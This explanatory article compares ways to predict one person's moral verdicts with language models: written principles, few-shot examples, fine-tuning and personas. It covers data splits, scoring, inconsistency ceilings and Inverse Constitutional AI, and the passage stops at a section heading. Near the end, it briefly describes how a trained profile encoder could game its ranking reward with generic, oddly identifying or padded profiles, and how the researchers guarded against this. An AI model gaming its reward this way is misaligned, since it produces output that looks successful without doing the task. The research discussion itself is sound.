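# Predicting one person's moral judgments: written principles, raw examples, fine-tuned models and personas compared

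## The prediction problem and four ways to approach it

Individual moral judgment prediction is the task of forecasting how a particular person will judge moral cases, given a sample of that person's earlier judgments or other information about them. A verdict is one person's judgment of one case, such as "wrong", "acceptable" or "patient A should get the kidney". In a typical study, researchers collect verdicts from each participant, give some of them to a predictor, and score its predictions against the rest, called held-out verdicts. In recent work the predictor is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

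Early research on machine morality aimed at people in general. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it treated morality as a prediction problem in which a model had to reproduce human moral judgments. Delphi, a well-known system, learned from a large bank of everyday judgments and gave the same answer no matter who asked. Such an answer doesn't predict the judgment of anyone who disagrees with it, and people disagree even about simple cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. In that study, 17.3% of the human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the answers from various language models.

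### An invented example

Suppose that a woman called Ines has judged ten short cases:

1. Cancelling dinner with a friend because a better invitation came along: wrong.
2. Missing a friend's birthday dinner to drive an injured neighbour to hospital: acceptable.
3. Telling a colleague that you love a haircut you dislike: wrong.
4. Telling a host that a bland meal was delicious: wrong.
5. Keeping quiet about a friend's poor singing when he hasn't asked: acceptable.
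6. Refusing to tell a curious neighbour why a friend got divorced: acceptable.
7. Telling a friend's boss that the friend is ill when he is at a football match: wrong.
8. Giving a spare concert ticket to a friend when a stranger wanted it more: acceptable.
9. Passing on to your husband a secret that you promised a friend to keep: wrong.
10. Returning a borrowed book a month after the date you promised, because you hadn't finished it: wrong.

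She has also judged two cases that we withhold from the predictor. In the cat case, you promised to feed a friend's cat over the weekend and didn't bother to go. In the sweater case, your grandmother asks whether you wear the sweater she knitted, and you say yes, though you have never worn it. Suppose most people call the cat case wrong and the sweater case acceptable. Ines calls both wrong.

A predictor that relied only on popular opinion would get the cat case right and the sweater case wrong. To do better, it has to use Ines's other verdicts. In cases 3 and 4, she condemned white lies that many people would let pass, but in cases 5 and 6, she didn't object to silence. She seems to object to saying something false, even out of kindness.

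### What each method gives the model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on vast amounts of text sets the weights so that the network can estimate what comes next in any passage. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. If the user describes the sweater case in the prompt and asks for "wrong" or "acceptable", the model assigns each answer a probability, and the more likely answer is the predicted verdict.

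Given a case $x$ and information $g$ about the person, the model estimates $p(y \mid x, g)$, the probability of each verdict $y$. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup to compare ways to describe a rater. If $g$ is empty, the model is a no-person baseline, which makes the same prediction for everybody. For Ines, the four methods would fill in $g$ as follows.

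| Method | What the model has to go on |
|---|---|
| Written principles | "Lying is wrong even when it is kind, but there is nothing wrong with keeping quiet. People should keep their promises unless someone urgently needs help. Friends come before strangers, though you shouldn't lie for them." |
| Few-shot prompting | The ten cases with her verdicts, placed in the prompt ahead of the new case |
| Fine-tuning | Weights that further training on verdicts has altered |
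| Persona | "Ines is 41, works as a pharmacist, lives in a mid-sized town and votes for the centre-left. On a values questionnaire she scores high on tradition." |

Few-shot prompting is the simplest of the four approaches to carry out. The prompt contains examples of the person's judgments, and the model must infer any pattern in them as it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights or require anyone to describe the pattern in words.

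Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case to assign higher probability to the verdicts people gave. Ten verdicts are very little to train on, so researchers can instead train one model on the verdicts of many people, adding to each case some information about who was judging. To save computing power, they often freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) trained one adapter for each of 19 values, rather than one for each person, and used a person's questionnaire answers to help choose which values should shape a reply.

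The same ten verdicts could be used for either few-shot prompting or fine-tuning. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as a mathematical function that takes a collection of examples and returns a probability for each possible answer to a new question. In the paper's idealised version, the order of the examples makes no difference. This is only approximately true in practice, because a real prompt has to put the examples in some order.

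A persona describes a person by demographics, questionnaire scores or an interview. A researcher could write one for Ines before she had judged anything. Personas vary in how much detail they give. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity as a stand-in for persona-based methods, so the model gets the same description for any two people who match on all four. Their alternative was a 57-item questionnaire that scores each of the 19 values relative to the person's own average. These scores separate people more finely, but a high score for tradition still leaves much uncertain about how someone would judge a case about a sweater in a drawer.

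The written-principles approach has two steps, often carried out by two models. An encoder turns Ines's ten verdicts into a principle text, a short list of general principles in ordinary language. A decoder then uses that text to predict her verdict on a new case. If the decoder receives the text but none of the verdicts, the arrangement is a text bottleneck, because everything specific to Ines has to pass through a few sentences that anyone can read. Any details the encoder leaves out are lost, but if predictions improve over the no-person baseline, a researcher knows that the improvement came through the text. If the prompt also included the ten verdicts, the researcher couldn't tell whether the text had contributed anything.

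The decoder still has to resolve much that the principle text leaves open. Suppose Ines has promised to keep her brother's surprise party secret, and he asks her outright whether there is going to be one. Silence would give it away. Her principle text counts against both lying and breaking promises, but doesn't rank them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule". They tested this on people's choices between two chatbot replies, pooled across many users. Keeping the principles fixed, they compared a language model that applied the whole list with a simple majority vote among the individual principles. The two procedures picked the same reply only 73% of the time, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Moral verdicts may behave differently, but it would be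 surprising if the problem went away. A principle text's score therefore always depends on the decoder as well as the text.

### Why anyone would want principles

Written principles are attractive because of what a person can do with the text. They would be hard to justify for prediction alone, because summarising someone's verdicts loses information. Sorensen and colleagues found that people's example ratings held more predictive information than written profiles drawn from them.

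*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) defines a scrutable user model as a plain-language summary of someone's preferences that the person can read and change, and that the system uses to make recommendations. In the film and travel setting of *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a user might delete a dislike that the system had wrongly inferred, or add an interest in horror films. Ines could edit her principles in the same way. After reading that promises bind "unless someone urgently needs help", she might add that a promise also lapses when the other person no longer cares about it, and every later prediction would take the new clause into account. She could check her ten verdicts for mistakes too, but she couldn't tell from them what the model had inferred, and she would learn nothing useful from a table of altered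 weights.

There is some evidence that such corrections help predict moral choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked participants to choose between actions in moral dilemmas. Their system had already extracted ten dimensions on which such actions differ, each with a plain-language label; one ran from "public" to "private". After each choice, participants saw short statements of what the system would infer about them. Depending on the version of the task, they could confirm or remove a statement, or change how strongly it expressed the preference. The system then fitted a preference model to the person's choices while keeping it close to what their edits implied. In a pre-registered experiment with 450 participants, the edits improved predictions of held-out choices, and participants preferred the resulting profiles to the alternatives. These structured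 edits to a statistical model were much more constrained than letting Ines rewrite a paragraph, so the result supports the general idea more than any particular way of writing principles.

The political philosopher John Rawls described something close to a principle text in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He called a set of principles an explication of some judgments if a competent person who applied the principles intelligently and consistently would reach the same judgments, case by case. The principles had to be expressible in ordinary language, and he wanted as few as possible, since a separate principle for every case would explain nothing. He also excluded judgments that people had reached by consciously applying a principle, because a principle can't be tested fairly on judgments it produced. Rawls wanted to explain judgments shared by many competent judges, whereas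 a principle text covers one person, who may not meet his standard of competence, and has to predict their judgments on cases that weren't used to write it.

Rawls later developed the method of reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. If Ines noticed that her principle about lying condemned the sweater lie, she could accept that verdict, or decide that lying to spare her grandmother's feelings was fine and soften the principle. Nelson Goodman had described the same process for logic. As the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes him, we amend a rule when it yields an inference we won't accept, and reject an inference when it violates a rule we won't amend. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium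 Precise*, turned the process into a formal model whose components are an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. An encoder adjusts only the principles and keeps the verdicts fixed, because they are the data. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes reflective equilibrium from mathematical optimisation, which looks for the best solution to an objective specified in advance.

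### Prediction and endorsement

A principle text could predict every one of Ines's verdicts and still be a bad guide to what is right. If she were prejudiced against some group, accurate principles would reproduce the prejudice. Rawls counted a match with considered judgments as a reason to accept a principle, but only if the judgments came from competent people in suitable conditions. He also added further tests, including whether the principle could win acceptance in open discussion. Even the full method of reflective equilibrium offers no guarantee. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that even if someone carries out the method conscientiously, we need not conclude that the resulting principles are justified. Critics of Delphi similarly complained that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when it had learned a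 description of the judgments in its data.

Accurate prediction also doesn't show that Ines endorses the principles. She might read the sentence about kind lies, agree that it fits her answers, and decide that she has been too hard on people. A person can also accept a description that doesn't fit. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people talk to a chatbot for about a month, then used AI to infer their values from the conversations. In a blind comparison, 75% of participants preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire answers, and 25% preferred the one the AI had inferred. One man had rated the security of his country five out of six. The AI rated it two, explaining that he didn't really think about the subject, when in fact it had never come up in the chats. After reading the explanation, he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues attribute his reaction to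 automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and distinguish perceived alignment from actual alignment. A study of whether people like their principle text therefore can't replace a test against held-out verdicts.

Some personalisation research has a goal other than predicting verdicts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want a model's advice to reflect the user's value priorities, and they state that they do not aim to predict users' choices. A method could do well at that and still predict poorly what Ines will say about the sweater.

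### The two questions

The four methods can be compared on how well they predict a person's held-out verdicts, and on how much of that success comes from the person's own data. The second comparison matters because a model can do well on most people simply by predicting the majority verdict. A correct prediction in Ines's cat case, for example, would be no evidence that the model had learned anything about her. The sweater case is more informative, but a program that answered "wrong" to every question would still get both of her held-out cases right.

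## Building a fair test: data, splits, scores and ceilings

To test a predictor on Ines, a researcher has to know which verdicts are hers. Many moral datasets don't record who gave each verdict. Norm Bank, the collection behind Delphi, gives each everyday situation a single label. The Scruples corpus, which comes from a Reddit forum, keeps the number of votes on each side of a case, which shows how much people disagreed but not who held which view. These datasets are still useful for studying a model's own verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), for example, combines Norm Bank with 250 Reddit posts and a set of dilemmas called MoralChoice.

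### Data that identify the judge

One of the largest collections that identifies who made each judgment comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters reply "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole". *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) linked 210,000 of these verdicts to 13,000 commenters who had each given more than five. Commenters choose which posts to judge, and about 70% of their verdicts are "not the asshole". *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may avoid the harsher label, or that posters may describe their own behaviour too kindly.

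Dickerson and colleagues used a smaller dataset from a controlled experiment. Each of the 132 participants made 40 choices between two kidney patients whose ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents varied at random.

The numbered raters in a dataset aren't always people. Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets and list only one, ValuePrism, as moral judgments. Its 4,500 "raters" appear to be written values. Results on ValuePrism therefore measure how well a model applies a stated value, which is easier than predicting Ines's judgments.

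To compare all four methods, researchers also need a description of each person. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) presents a model that predicts how individual annotators classify the moral content of texts. The annotators had supplied demographic details, political views and answers to a moral questionnaire, but the researchers couldn't obtain this information. Without it, they could learn each annotator's habits but not check whether a persona would have predicted them.

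### Splits

The researcher then decides which verdicts to hold out. The simplest method is to pick them at random, but this leaks a lot of information about them into the training data. For example, the training data could include other people's verdicts on the sweater case, and the model could learn from them that most people excuse the lie.

| Split | What is new at test time | What the model may have trained on |
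|---|---|---|
| By verdict, at random | Only this person's verdict on this case | Other people's verdicts on the case, and the person's verdicts on other cases |
| By person | The person | Other people's verdicts on the case |
| By case | The case | The person's verdicts on other cases |
| By both | The person and the case | Neither |

Whether overlap between the training and test sets is a flaw depends on the purpose. A service that predicts its existing users' verdicts can fairly train on their old ones. A method meant for newcomers should be tested on people who are absent from the training set, though it may still receive some of their verdicts when it makes its predictions. Sorensen and colleagues put half their raters in the training set and half in the test set. They also divided each rater's ratings into at least two for describing the rater and at least two for the model to predict.

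The choice of split can greatly change the measured accuracy. Plepi and colleagues tested five ways of representing commenters on the Reddit verdicts. With a random split, all five scored 84–86%. With a split by person, four of the five still scored 84–86%. With a split by case, all five fell to 67–70%, slightly below the 71% they would have scored by always guessing the same verdict.

One of the five models received nothing about a commenter except an arbitrary ID. In the split by person, the IDs in the test set never appeared in training, so they couldn't have helped the model, but it still scored 84.3%. Nearly all of that accuracy must have come from training on other people's judgments of the same posts. When Henderson and colleagues reused the data with different samples of each commenter's other writing, they reached only 66–71% on new posts, again close to the accuracy of a constant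 guess.

Splitting by both person and case is the strictest option, but it wastes data. Suppose everyone has judged every case, and 80% of the people and 80% of the cases go into training. Only 64% of the verdicts are available for training and 4% for testing. The researcher has to discard the other 32%, which pair a training person with a test case or the reverse. Plepi and colleagues rejected this option because the smaller dataset would have affected the comparison.

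Test cases can also leak through a language model's original training text, which could include, for example, a Reddit post from 2019 and its comments. To reduce this risk, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used only posts from January to March 2025, which were too recent to be in many known training collections.

### Scores

Accuracy, the share of held-out verdicts that the predictor gets right, means little without a comparison. In Plepi and colleagues' split by person, the fifth model scored 70.2% on accuracy and 41.2% on macro F1, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. A program that always answered "not the asshole" would get almost exactly the same scores, so the model had probably learned little more than to give that answer.

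The majority verdict is harder to beat than the constant guess because it can differ from case to case. If 90 of 100 people call a case wrong and 10 call it acceptable, predicting the majority verdict for everyone is correct for 90 of them. To test whether a predictor has learned more than the majority verdict, a researcher can calculate, for each case separately, the correlation across people between predicted and actual verdicts.

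| Predictions | Dissenters identified | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" for everybody | 0 of 10 | 90% | Undefined, since the predictions don't vary |
| "Acceptable" for ten people picked at random | 1 of 10, on average | 82% | 0 |
| "Acceptable" for ten people picked with some knowledge of them | 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.44 |

The random picks reach 82% accuracy with a correlation of zero. The informed picks are no more accurate than predicting "wrong" for everyone, but they contain information about who disagrees. This distinction matters for digital twins, which are models built to answer as a particular person would.

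Researchers have to calculate the correlation within each case and then average the results. If they pooled the cases first, a predictor could get a high correlation just by predicting that people condemn neglecting a cat more than fibbing about a sweater. The score also requires many people to judge the same case, so it isn't available for the 132 people in the kidney data, who each saw a different series of patients.

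Log loss takes account of the model's confidence. For each held-out verdict, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If Ines says "wrong" and the model gave that answer a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.07 bits. At 0.55 it is 0.86 bits, although both predictions count as correct. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gave her answer a probability of only 0.05, the loss is 4.32 bits.

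### The no-person baseline and usable information

A no-person baseline has to match the model under test in everything except the information about the person. It should start from the same weights, train on the same cases and be tested on the same held-out verdicts. If a researcher compared a fine-tuned model that had Ines's principles with a model that had neither the principles nor the fine-tuning, the difference in scores would include the effect of anything the first model had learned from fine-tuning about people in general.

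Sorensen and colleagues measure the difference as usable information:

$$I(R \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

Here $X$ is the case, $Y$ the verdict and $R$ the information the model receives about the person. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average held-out log loss without $R$, and $H(Y \mid X, R)$ is the loss with it. In theory, each is the loss of the best predictor in some family of models. In practice, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model twice, once with $R$ and once without, and tested both versions on raters who were not in the training data.

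Suppose the two versions gave these probabilities to Ines's actual answer, "wrong":

| | Cat case | Sweater case | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-person baseline | 0.9 (0.15 bits) | 0.3 (1.74 bits) | 0.94 bits |
| With her principle text | 0.9 (0.15 bits) | 0.7 (0.51 bits) | 0.33 bits |

The usable information is 0.94 − 0.33 = 0.61 bits per verdict, all of it from the sweater case. If her principle text had raised the probability of her actual verdict only from 0.3 to 0.45, the model would still have predicted "acceptable", so its accuracy wouldn't have changed, but the loss would have fallen. A real estimate averages over thousands of verdicts from many people.

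The information is called "usable" because the estimate also depends on the decoder. The estimate can even be negative if the extra text makes the model's predictions worse. The method partly corrects for leaks in a split by person. Both versions had access to other people's judgments of the test cases, so most of the benefit cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Dividing accuracy itself into a share due to the person and a share due to general opinion requires further assumptions.

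### How many verdicts are enough?

Dickerson and colleagues also fitted simple statistical models separately to each person, using 20 of that person's kidney choices, and tested them on the other 20. Average accuracies across the 132 people were 77% and 82%. For any one person, 20 test choices give only a rough estimate of accuracy.

If a predictor's true accuracy for one person is $p$ and it is tested on $n$ independent held-out verdicts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 75% accuracy with 20 verdicts, this is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 20} \approx 0.097$, or 9.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%, which covers both a nearly useless predictor and an excellent one. Reducing the standard error to five points takes 75 held-out verdicts, and reducing it to three points takes more than 200.

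Pooling the 132 people gives 2,640 held-out verdicts. If these were independent and equally predictable, the standard error of the average score would be about 0.8 points. Because some people are more predictable than others, a more careful calculation treats each person as one unit and divides the standard deviation of their scores by the square root of 132, which would usually give about one point. Either error is small enough to compare methods by their averages, but the evidence of how well the predictor works for Ines is still only her 20 verdicts.

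For the same reason, it is hard to tell which people a method works best for. Even if the predictor's true accuracy were 75% for all 132 people, chance alone would give about 13 of them a score of 60% or less and about 12 a score of 90% or more. Plepi and colleagues reported that their models worked much better for some commenters than for others, among 715 people with at least ten test verdicts each. An accuracy of 70% measured on ten verdicts has a standard error of 14 points, so a good part of that variation may be noise.

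### The ceiling set by inconsistency

No predictor can always be right about someone who answers the same question differently on different days. The usual evidence of this inconsistency is retest agreement, which measures how often a person repeats a verdict. The ceiling, or the highest accuracy a predictor can reach, is higher than retest agreement.

Suppose that Ines has a settled verdict on every case, and that each time someone asks, she gives the opposite answer with probability $e$, where $e$ is less than one half. Two answers to the same question agree if she gives her settled verdict both times or flips both times:

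$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

A perfect predictor would always predict her settled verdict and would be right with probability $1-e$. If $e$ is 10%, the best possible accuracy is 90%, but her retest agreement is only $1 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 82\%$, because it compares two noisy answers instead of one prediction with one noisy answer. The accuracy ceiling for an observed agreement $A$ is $(1 + \sqrt{2A-1})/2$.

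This affects "normalised" scores, which divide a predictor's accuracy by retest agreement and are common in work on digital twins. In the example, a predictor with 82% accuracy would get a normalised score of 100%, though its accuracy could still rise by eight points. A perfect predictor would get 110%. A coin toss would get 61%, because the division doesn't correct for the half of the answers that guessing would get right. Reporting the raw accuracy and the estimated ceiling side by side is safer.

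The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- **There are two possible verdicts.** Some versions of the kidney task let people choose to flip a coin, which needs a different formula.
- **The flip rate is the same for every case.** If Ines never wavered on half the cases and flipped 20% of the time on the rest, her retest agreement would be 84%. The formula would give a ceiling of 91%, when the true figure is 90%.
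- **Flips are independent.** If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, agreement will be too high and so will the estimated ceiling.
- **Flips are unpredictable, and her settled verdict stays the same.** If she becomes harsher when she is tired, a predictor that knows the time of day could beat the ceiling. If she has changed her mind, part of the disagreement isn't noise at all.

### How stable are moral verdicts?

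The most detailed evidence on this concerns kidney allocation. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their attributes shuffled. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants' own more frequent choice made up about 99% of their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% on three controversial pairs.

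This measure of stability corresponds to $1-e$ rather than to retest agreement, so it estimates the ceiling directly. It slightly overestimates the ceiling because the more frequent choice always accounts for at least half the answers. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would average about 59% stability. Even so, it suggests that no predictor could do much better than 86–88% on these controversial pairs. If everyone had been equally unstable, retest agreement would have been around 77%. The expected agreement is somewhat higher because some people never wavered and others were close to random.

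Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the flips. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and when a pop-up window let them go back, they did so less than 2% of the time. Their answers were less stable when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. These close calls also reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

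Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions across every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The gap is surprisingly small, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the models of different people were fitted to all of their sessions, while each same-person model was fitted to only 60 answers. Even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error, models of separate sessions agreed only 88–89% of the time.

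*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, examined how instability affects prediction. Over three to five sessions, its 404 participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable people, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed after training. A random split would hide this decline, because it mixes later verdicts into the training data. If the aim is to predict what someone will say next month, the held-out verdicts should come after the ones used for training.

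Some of these changes may have been real changes of mind. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

Interviews give a better view of the process. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their kidney choices aloud. Four changed their minds about what was relevant as they reasoned, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. One interviewee had said that a patient's capacity for work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. For people like this, there may be no settled verdict to predict, and written principles based on their first few answers could be out of date by the end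 of the session.

All of this evidence comes from members of the public making hypothetical choices about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8–20% of participants reversed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Judgments about broken promises and white lies could be either more or less stable.

### How stable is the model?

The predictor can be inconsistent too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four language models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for their own verdicts on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. When they repeated a question unchanged, the verdict changed in 4–13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, but retelling the conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

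The format of the question mattered about as much. On unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the answers, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Across a larger sample that included edited posts, verdicts from different structured formats matched only 67.6% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were also sensitive to the format. The study used five possible verdicts, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between "wrong" and "acceptable". Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

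These were the models' own opinions rather than predictions about a person, but a prompted no-person baseline could show the same effects. Adding a principle text also lengthens the prompt and moves the instructions further from the case, and either change could alter a verdict whatever the text says about Ines. A researcher can check for this by giving the model another participant's principles in the same layout and by repeating the comparison with several wordings. If Ines's own principles improve the predictions by three points in one format but worsen them in another, the improvement is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about her.

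## Writing a person's principles from their verdicts and applying them

The written-principles method can fail at either step. The encoder may write principles that miss what matters to Ines, or the decoder may misapply good ones. Researchers have studied both steps mainly with choices between two chatbot replies, where a typical principle is "Select the response that is more concise". They have studied moral verdicts much less, so most of the available numbers concern which chatbot replies people prefer.

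### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, starts with a written list of principles, called a constitution, and has a model judge replies by it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this around. They start with the judgments and look for the list. Given a person's or a group's choices $p_o$, they want the constitution $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that best enables a model $M$ to reproduce them:

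$$\arg\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_M(c)$ stands for the choices the model makes with the list in its prompt. Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so Findeis and colleagues approximate the answer in five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model looks at one comparison at a time, with the choice marked, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. It does this with two prompts, one of which asks for rules that select bad features, because a single prompt rarely gave enough variety.
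2. **Cluster.** Another model converts each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups.
3. **Deduplicate.** The program picks one rule at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model goes back through the comparisons and records which reply each rule favours, or that the rule isn't relevant. The program checks these "votes" against the actual choices.
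5. **Keep the best.** The program drops rules that don't help and rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

The procedure carries over to Ines's verdicts if a rule can favour "wrong", "acceptable" or neither. From the haircut case, a model might propose "Lying is wrong even when it is kind" and "Flattering a colleague's appearance is wrong". From the bland meal it might propose "Pleasant falsehoods are wrong", which would probably join the rule about kind lies in one cluster. Testing the surviving rules on her ten cases could give these results:

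| Candidate principle | Relevant cases | Correct | Incorrect | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is wrong even when it is kind | 3, 4, 7 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Breaking a promise is wrong | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Keeping quiet is acceptable | 5, 6 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Flattering a colleague's appearance is wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Friends come before strangers | 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The promise rule fails on case 2, the injured neighbour. The rule about friends fails on case 7, the lie to a friend's boss, if the model counts the boss as a stranger. The basic procedure can only keep or drop a rule, so it can't produce the exceptions in Ines's principle text, "unless someone urgently needs help" and "though you shouldn't lie for them". Adding them means rewriting the rules that nearly work.

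The rule about flattering colleagues meets the cut-off because one case in ten is exactly 10%. With so few verdicts, the cut-off can't remove a rule that describes only one case.

### What the procedure achieves

Findeis and colleagues tried their method on two users of Chatbot Arena, a website that collects people's choices between chatbot replies. The method produced a list of three principles for each user. They then tested how well GPT-4o reproduced each user's choices with that user's list, the other user's list, or no list. The scores are averages over six runs.

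| | User A (12 choices) | User B (9 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Own principles | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| Other user's principles | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| No principles | 83.3% | 88.9% |

Swapping the lists is the right kind of comparison because it shows whether the principles are specific to the person. But the differences are tiny. User A's own list raised the score from 10 of 12 choices to about 11, and User B's from 8 of 9 to about 8½. The researchers had also picked these users because their preferences differed, and they tested the lists on the same choices that had produced them. The experiment therefore shows that three sentences can describe a dozen past choices, but not that they can predict new ones.

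Pooled choices give better evidence that the principles generalise. Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged every pair of replies. They derived principles from 65 majority choices and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 72.6% of the test choices without any principles and 68.5% with them. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the reply people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 26.9% of the reversed test choices without principles and 66.4% with principles derived from the reversed data.

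The list of principles helped when the data contradicted what the model would have guessed without it. For Ines, written principles could therefore help most on cases like the sweater, where she disagrees with most people. But reversed labels are an unusually easy kind of disagreement to capture. The model only needs to choose the worse reply, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make it do so throughout. A general reversal wouldn't fit Ines, who disagrees with most people about white lies but agrees with them about cats.

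### Asking once for a list

A simpler encoder puts all of a person's verdicts in one prompt and asks the model to describe the person's values, as Sorensen and colleagues did to write their value profiles. This lets the model compare cases. Ines's distinction between lying and silence is easiest to see when the haircut and the bland meal appear with the bad singing and the neighbour's question, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI proposes its rules from one case at a time. When Findeis and colleagues showed the model five comparisons together, agreement rose on two of their four test sets, including from 66.4% to 72.1% on the reversed AlpacaEval data, and fell on the other two.

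The single prompt includes no check on the answer. When the researchers removed the testing and filtering steps and picked rules at random from the clusters, agreement on the reversed data dropped from 66.4% to 40.8%, and it fell substantially on the other three sets too. Models evidently produce plausible explanations of a choice much more easily than correct ones. They also tend to default to their own preferences. When GPT-4o wrote principles for each reversed comparison without access to any labelled choices, it scored 30.2%, little better than with no principles.

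Clifford and colleagues estimate that one run takes roughly 100 calls to a language model to propose rules and 10,000 to test them. One person with a few dozen verdicts would require far fewer calls. A researcher could also combine the approaches by asking once for a list of rules and then testing each rule.

### Debates and training

Two papers from June 2026 derive the principles differently. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue that a single explanation of each choice misses much of the reasoning behind it. They have a model play several personas who debate why someone preferred one text to another, then distil the competing reasons into principles. This could help with Ines's verdict on the late book. She may have condemned the lateness because it broke a promise, because the book belonged to someone else, or because the borrower put her own enjoyment first.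 A debate would include all three explanations as candidates, and other verdicts could help to decide between them. On two benchmarks of preferences about creative work, the method predicted choices better on average than earlier principle-based methods. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the resulting lists, which is much weaker evidence for the method than its predictions.

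Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, train the encoder itself. It reads a person's 15 most recent recorded activities and writes a profile, while the next activity stays hidden. A second model, the judge, then does two ranking tasks:

- Given the profile, it ranks the person's hidden activity among eight belonging to other people.
- Given the hidden activity, it ranks the person's profile among eight other profiles.

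The encoder's reward on each task is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct item. The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Training then makes high-scoring profiles more likely.

Each task prevents a way of gaming the other. If only the ranking of activities counted, the encoder could write a generic profile that fits almost everyone's behaviour. It could include an oddity that identifies the person but reveals little about what they do if only the ranking of profiles counted. Even with both tasks, the encoder could pad a profile with broadly applicable filler until any activity looked plausible, so Ju and colleagues added a penalty for length.

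They tested the method on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark, where it matched or beat larger commercial models and encoders trained on labelled examples of the final task. In one LaMP task the activities are academic papers, so a profile that mentions catalysts will easily pick out a chemist. Moral verdicts would be a harder test. If everyone in a study judged the same cases, the hidden items would differ only in the verdict. A profile could then score well only by capturing where its owner disagrees with other people, which a principle text for Ines also needs to do.

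### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

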